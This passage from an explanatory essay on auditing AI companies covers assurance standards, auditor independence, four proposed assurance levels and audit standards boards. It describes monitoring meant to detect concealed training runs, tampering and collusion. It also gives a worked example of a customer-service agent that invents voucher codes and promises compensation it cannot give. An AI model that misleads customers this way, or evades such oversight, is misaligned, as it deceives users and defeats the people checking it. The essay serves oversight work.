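| Methods | Refunds drawn at random, or chosen because they looked odd | Treating a collection of odd cases as a failure rate |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Office jobs, because the vendor did not include them | Thinking that the auditor checked every use |
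| Who set the scope | The vendor chose the three employers | Assuming that these employers are typical |
| Disagreements | The vendor disputes how the auditor counted withdrawn applications | Believing that both sides accept the figure |

The reason for an exclusion matters because running out of time is different from being refused access by the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should normally refuse a job if the client's limits would prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion.

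Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record the company's objections and its own response to them, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disagreements. The vendor of the ranking tool could then prove that 40 applicants had withdrawn, but it couldn't negotiate the removal of the word "except" from the conclusion.

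Some details, such as a working method of attack, have to stay confidential. Under the same proposal, the company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor attests is fair. People disagree about who should decide what to remove. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes a plan that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The published version should at least mark each redaction and give the reason for it.

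Companies may also prefer to display a badge instead of a report. Under ISAE 3000, auditors can't convey a conclusion with a symbol alone, so a written report has to be readily available, for example through a link.

### Independence and conflicts of interest

A report can disclose everything in the table and still be too kind to the auditee. The accountants' code of ethics, which ISAE 3000 incorporates, groups the threats to an auditor's objectivity into five types:

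- Self-interest: the auditor hopes for next year's contract.
- Self-review: the auditor helped design the refund approval and now tests it.
- Advocacy: the auditor recommends the ranking tool to other employers.
- Familiarity: the auditor has worked with the vendor's staff for years.
- Intimidation: the vendor threatens to sue over a bad result.

The code requires independence in appearance as well as in mind, since a reader can't inspect the auditor's motives.

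In November 2026, Desai criticised the White House accord, in which six AI companies promised outside assessments, for not defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her assurance firm, Schellman, would probably gain business if governments or customers insisted on accredited assessors. That is a reason to be careful with her remedies, which include minimum qualifications for assessors, but anyone can check that the accord lacks the definitions she says are missing.

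A minimum definition may not be enough either. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points out that auditors under New York's hiring law have an incentive to meet only the regulation's independence requirements, however weak. The paper warns of "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from or even excuses the harms it was supposed to prevent.

Financial conflicts of interest are the hardest to remove. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that even then an auditor may expect a favourable report to bring more work. In other fields, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's total fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Few companies build the most capable models, so a firm that specialises in auditing them could easily get more than that share from one client. Brundage and colleagues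 also want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and call for payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

Familiarity is also difficult because an auditor needs close contact to learn anything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors with a desk in the office and invitations to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. Rotating auditors would help, though each new team would have to learn the company from the beginning.

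### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The levels grade confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so a conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor could have a high AAL.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
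|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
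| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

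AAL-1 and ISAE 3000 both use the term "limited assurance", but the two kinds of assurance are not interchangeable. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, but they still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. With very high uncertainty, they estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

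In January 2026, only AAL-1 was considered achievable immediately, and AAL-2 was expected to become feasible by the middle of the year. Under the same forecast, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The main obstacle to the higher levels is establishing that the company hasn't left something out, such as a second model without safeguards. One approach is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company can account for. Suppose the company can account for 92% of its chips' capacity, and a dangerous training run would need 5%. The remaining 8% is enough for such a run, so the auditor can't rule one out. To trust the company's records, the auditor would also need logs that reveal tampering.

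The auditors would need automated monitoring to notice changes as they happen, and a way to examine valuable secrets without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware for this purpose, but only on small systems outside normal operation. At AAL-3, someone other than the auditee would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would read the unredacted reports. AAL-4 would add several independent audit teams and probably government involvement.

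The levels are a reasoned proposal, and nobody has shown how much more auditors find at each level. Experiments with planted faults suggest that deeper access can help, though auditors don't always use it well. The years of close work at AAL-3 would increase the familiarity that Chiodo warns about. Independent payment and oversight are therefore more important there than at AAL-1.

### What auditors reported about their own practice

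Ordinary AI audits have been far less formal. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries about how they audit AI. Most worked for outside firms, and nearly all their clients were private companies.

Almost every audit produced a technical report, but these reports were almost exclusively for readers inside the company. Public reporting was mostly hypothetical, and the auditors did not control it. Many auditors knew that the line between their auditing and consulting was blurred, and some doubted that they were doing "true" auditing.

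The researchers also asked how the auditors measured success. Some pointed to a smaller disparity between groups or a more accurate model. Others considered an audit successful if they finished the report or if the client adopted their recommendations. Many had no specific measure, and several were surprised by the question. Without a specific measure, neither an audit firm nor its clients can tell whether its audits make systems safer.

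The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before New York's hiring law and the EU's platform rules led to published audits. The finding about public reporting is therefore partly out of date for audits that the law requires, but voluntary audits may well be as private as before. The researchers approached 100 people, and those who agreed to talk may differ from the rest.

### Turning a finding into next year's criterion

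One measure of success is whether a problem has become rarer by the next audit. To find out, the auditor has to turn the finding into a check that a colleague can repeat a year later. The invented voucher codes show how this could work.

1. **Reproduce it.** The testers saw the fault in one conversation. A new tester writes 50 different complaints about late parcels and runs each one ten times on the current version. The agent invents a code in 40 of the 500 conversations, or 8%, so the fault isn't peculiar to the first complaint.
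2. **Define a measure.** The auditor counts the share of conversations in which the agent offers a code that is missing from the retailer's voucher database. Software can check this.
3. **Check its validity.** Two people read 100 of the conversations and find 20 false promises of compensation. The measure caught only eight, because in the other 12 the agent promised money without giving a code. The auditor widens the measure to any compensation that the retailer's records don't support, and tries it on new conversations. The auditor should also compare the test complaints with real ones, which may be angrier or less clear.
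4. **Set a threshold.** The retailer decides before the next test that false promises may occur in at most 1% of such conversations. By the sampling formula for refunds, the auditor would need 299 conversations without a false promise to support that with 95% confidence. They should be 299 different complaints, since replays of one complaint reveal little about the others.
5. **Add an expiry date.** The criterion lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the retailer changes the language model or lets the agent issue real vouchers. Someone then has to renew, revise or drop it.

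If the fault doesn't recur in the first step, or the third step doesn't produce a valid measure, the finding should stay in the open-ended part of the next audit. A bad criterion would be worse than none, because the retailer could meet it and stop looking for the fault.

Expiry dates matter because the technology changes fast. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that when her team returned to a system, it couldn't simply reuse the measures it had developed the year before. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them change, and the same reasoning applies to criteria. They also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Otherwise, the retailer could correct the agent's answers to the 299 test complaints and leave the fault in place for everyone else.

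### Standing boards for audit standards

If each auditor writes such criteria alone, next year's results will be comparable only within one company. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a permanent "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The body would be a non-profit that sets standards for AI auditors, inspects their work, and withdraws accreditation from those who fall short. A government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency to compete for specialists. To inspect an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

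One objection to standards boards is that they can take years to revise a standard, while AI systems change within months. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed while revising the methods often.

Another problem is that the industry, the audit firms or a single government could capture the board. The paper proposes appointing many members from outside both industries, drawing funds from several sources, and letting more than one government appoint and remove members. These safeguards seem sensible, but they would probably make the board slower, which would worsen the first problem.

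A board might also lack agreed knowledge on which to base its standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that experts disagree about how to define fairness mathematically, and that nobody has settled who should write the standards. There may be too few auditors to apply the standards. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If a board demands more than the available auditors can do, some will work less thoroughly than the standards require.

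These objections are strongest against standards for the tests themselves and much weaker against rules on disclosure and independence. Those rules would rarely need revision, and an auditor can name the system's version, the access received and the person who set the scope without knowing the best way to test for dangerous abilities. A board could start with these rules, inspect a sample of audits each year, and adopt common tests only after different auditors had obtained similar results with them.

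When companies choose their own auditors, the auditors depend on their clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would both accredit auditors and fund audits. This would reduce that dependence, but a body that pays for audits has some reason to overlook their faults. It would be safer to have one body pay the auditors and another inspect them.
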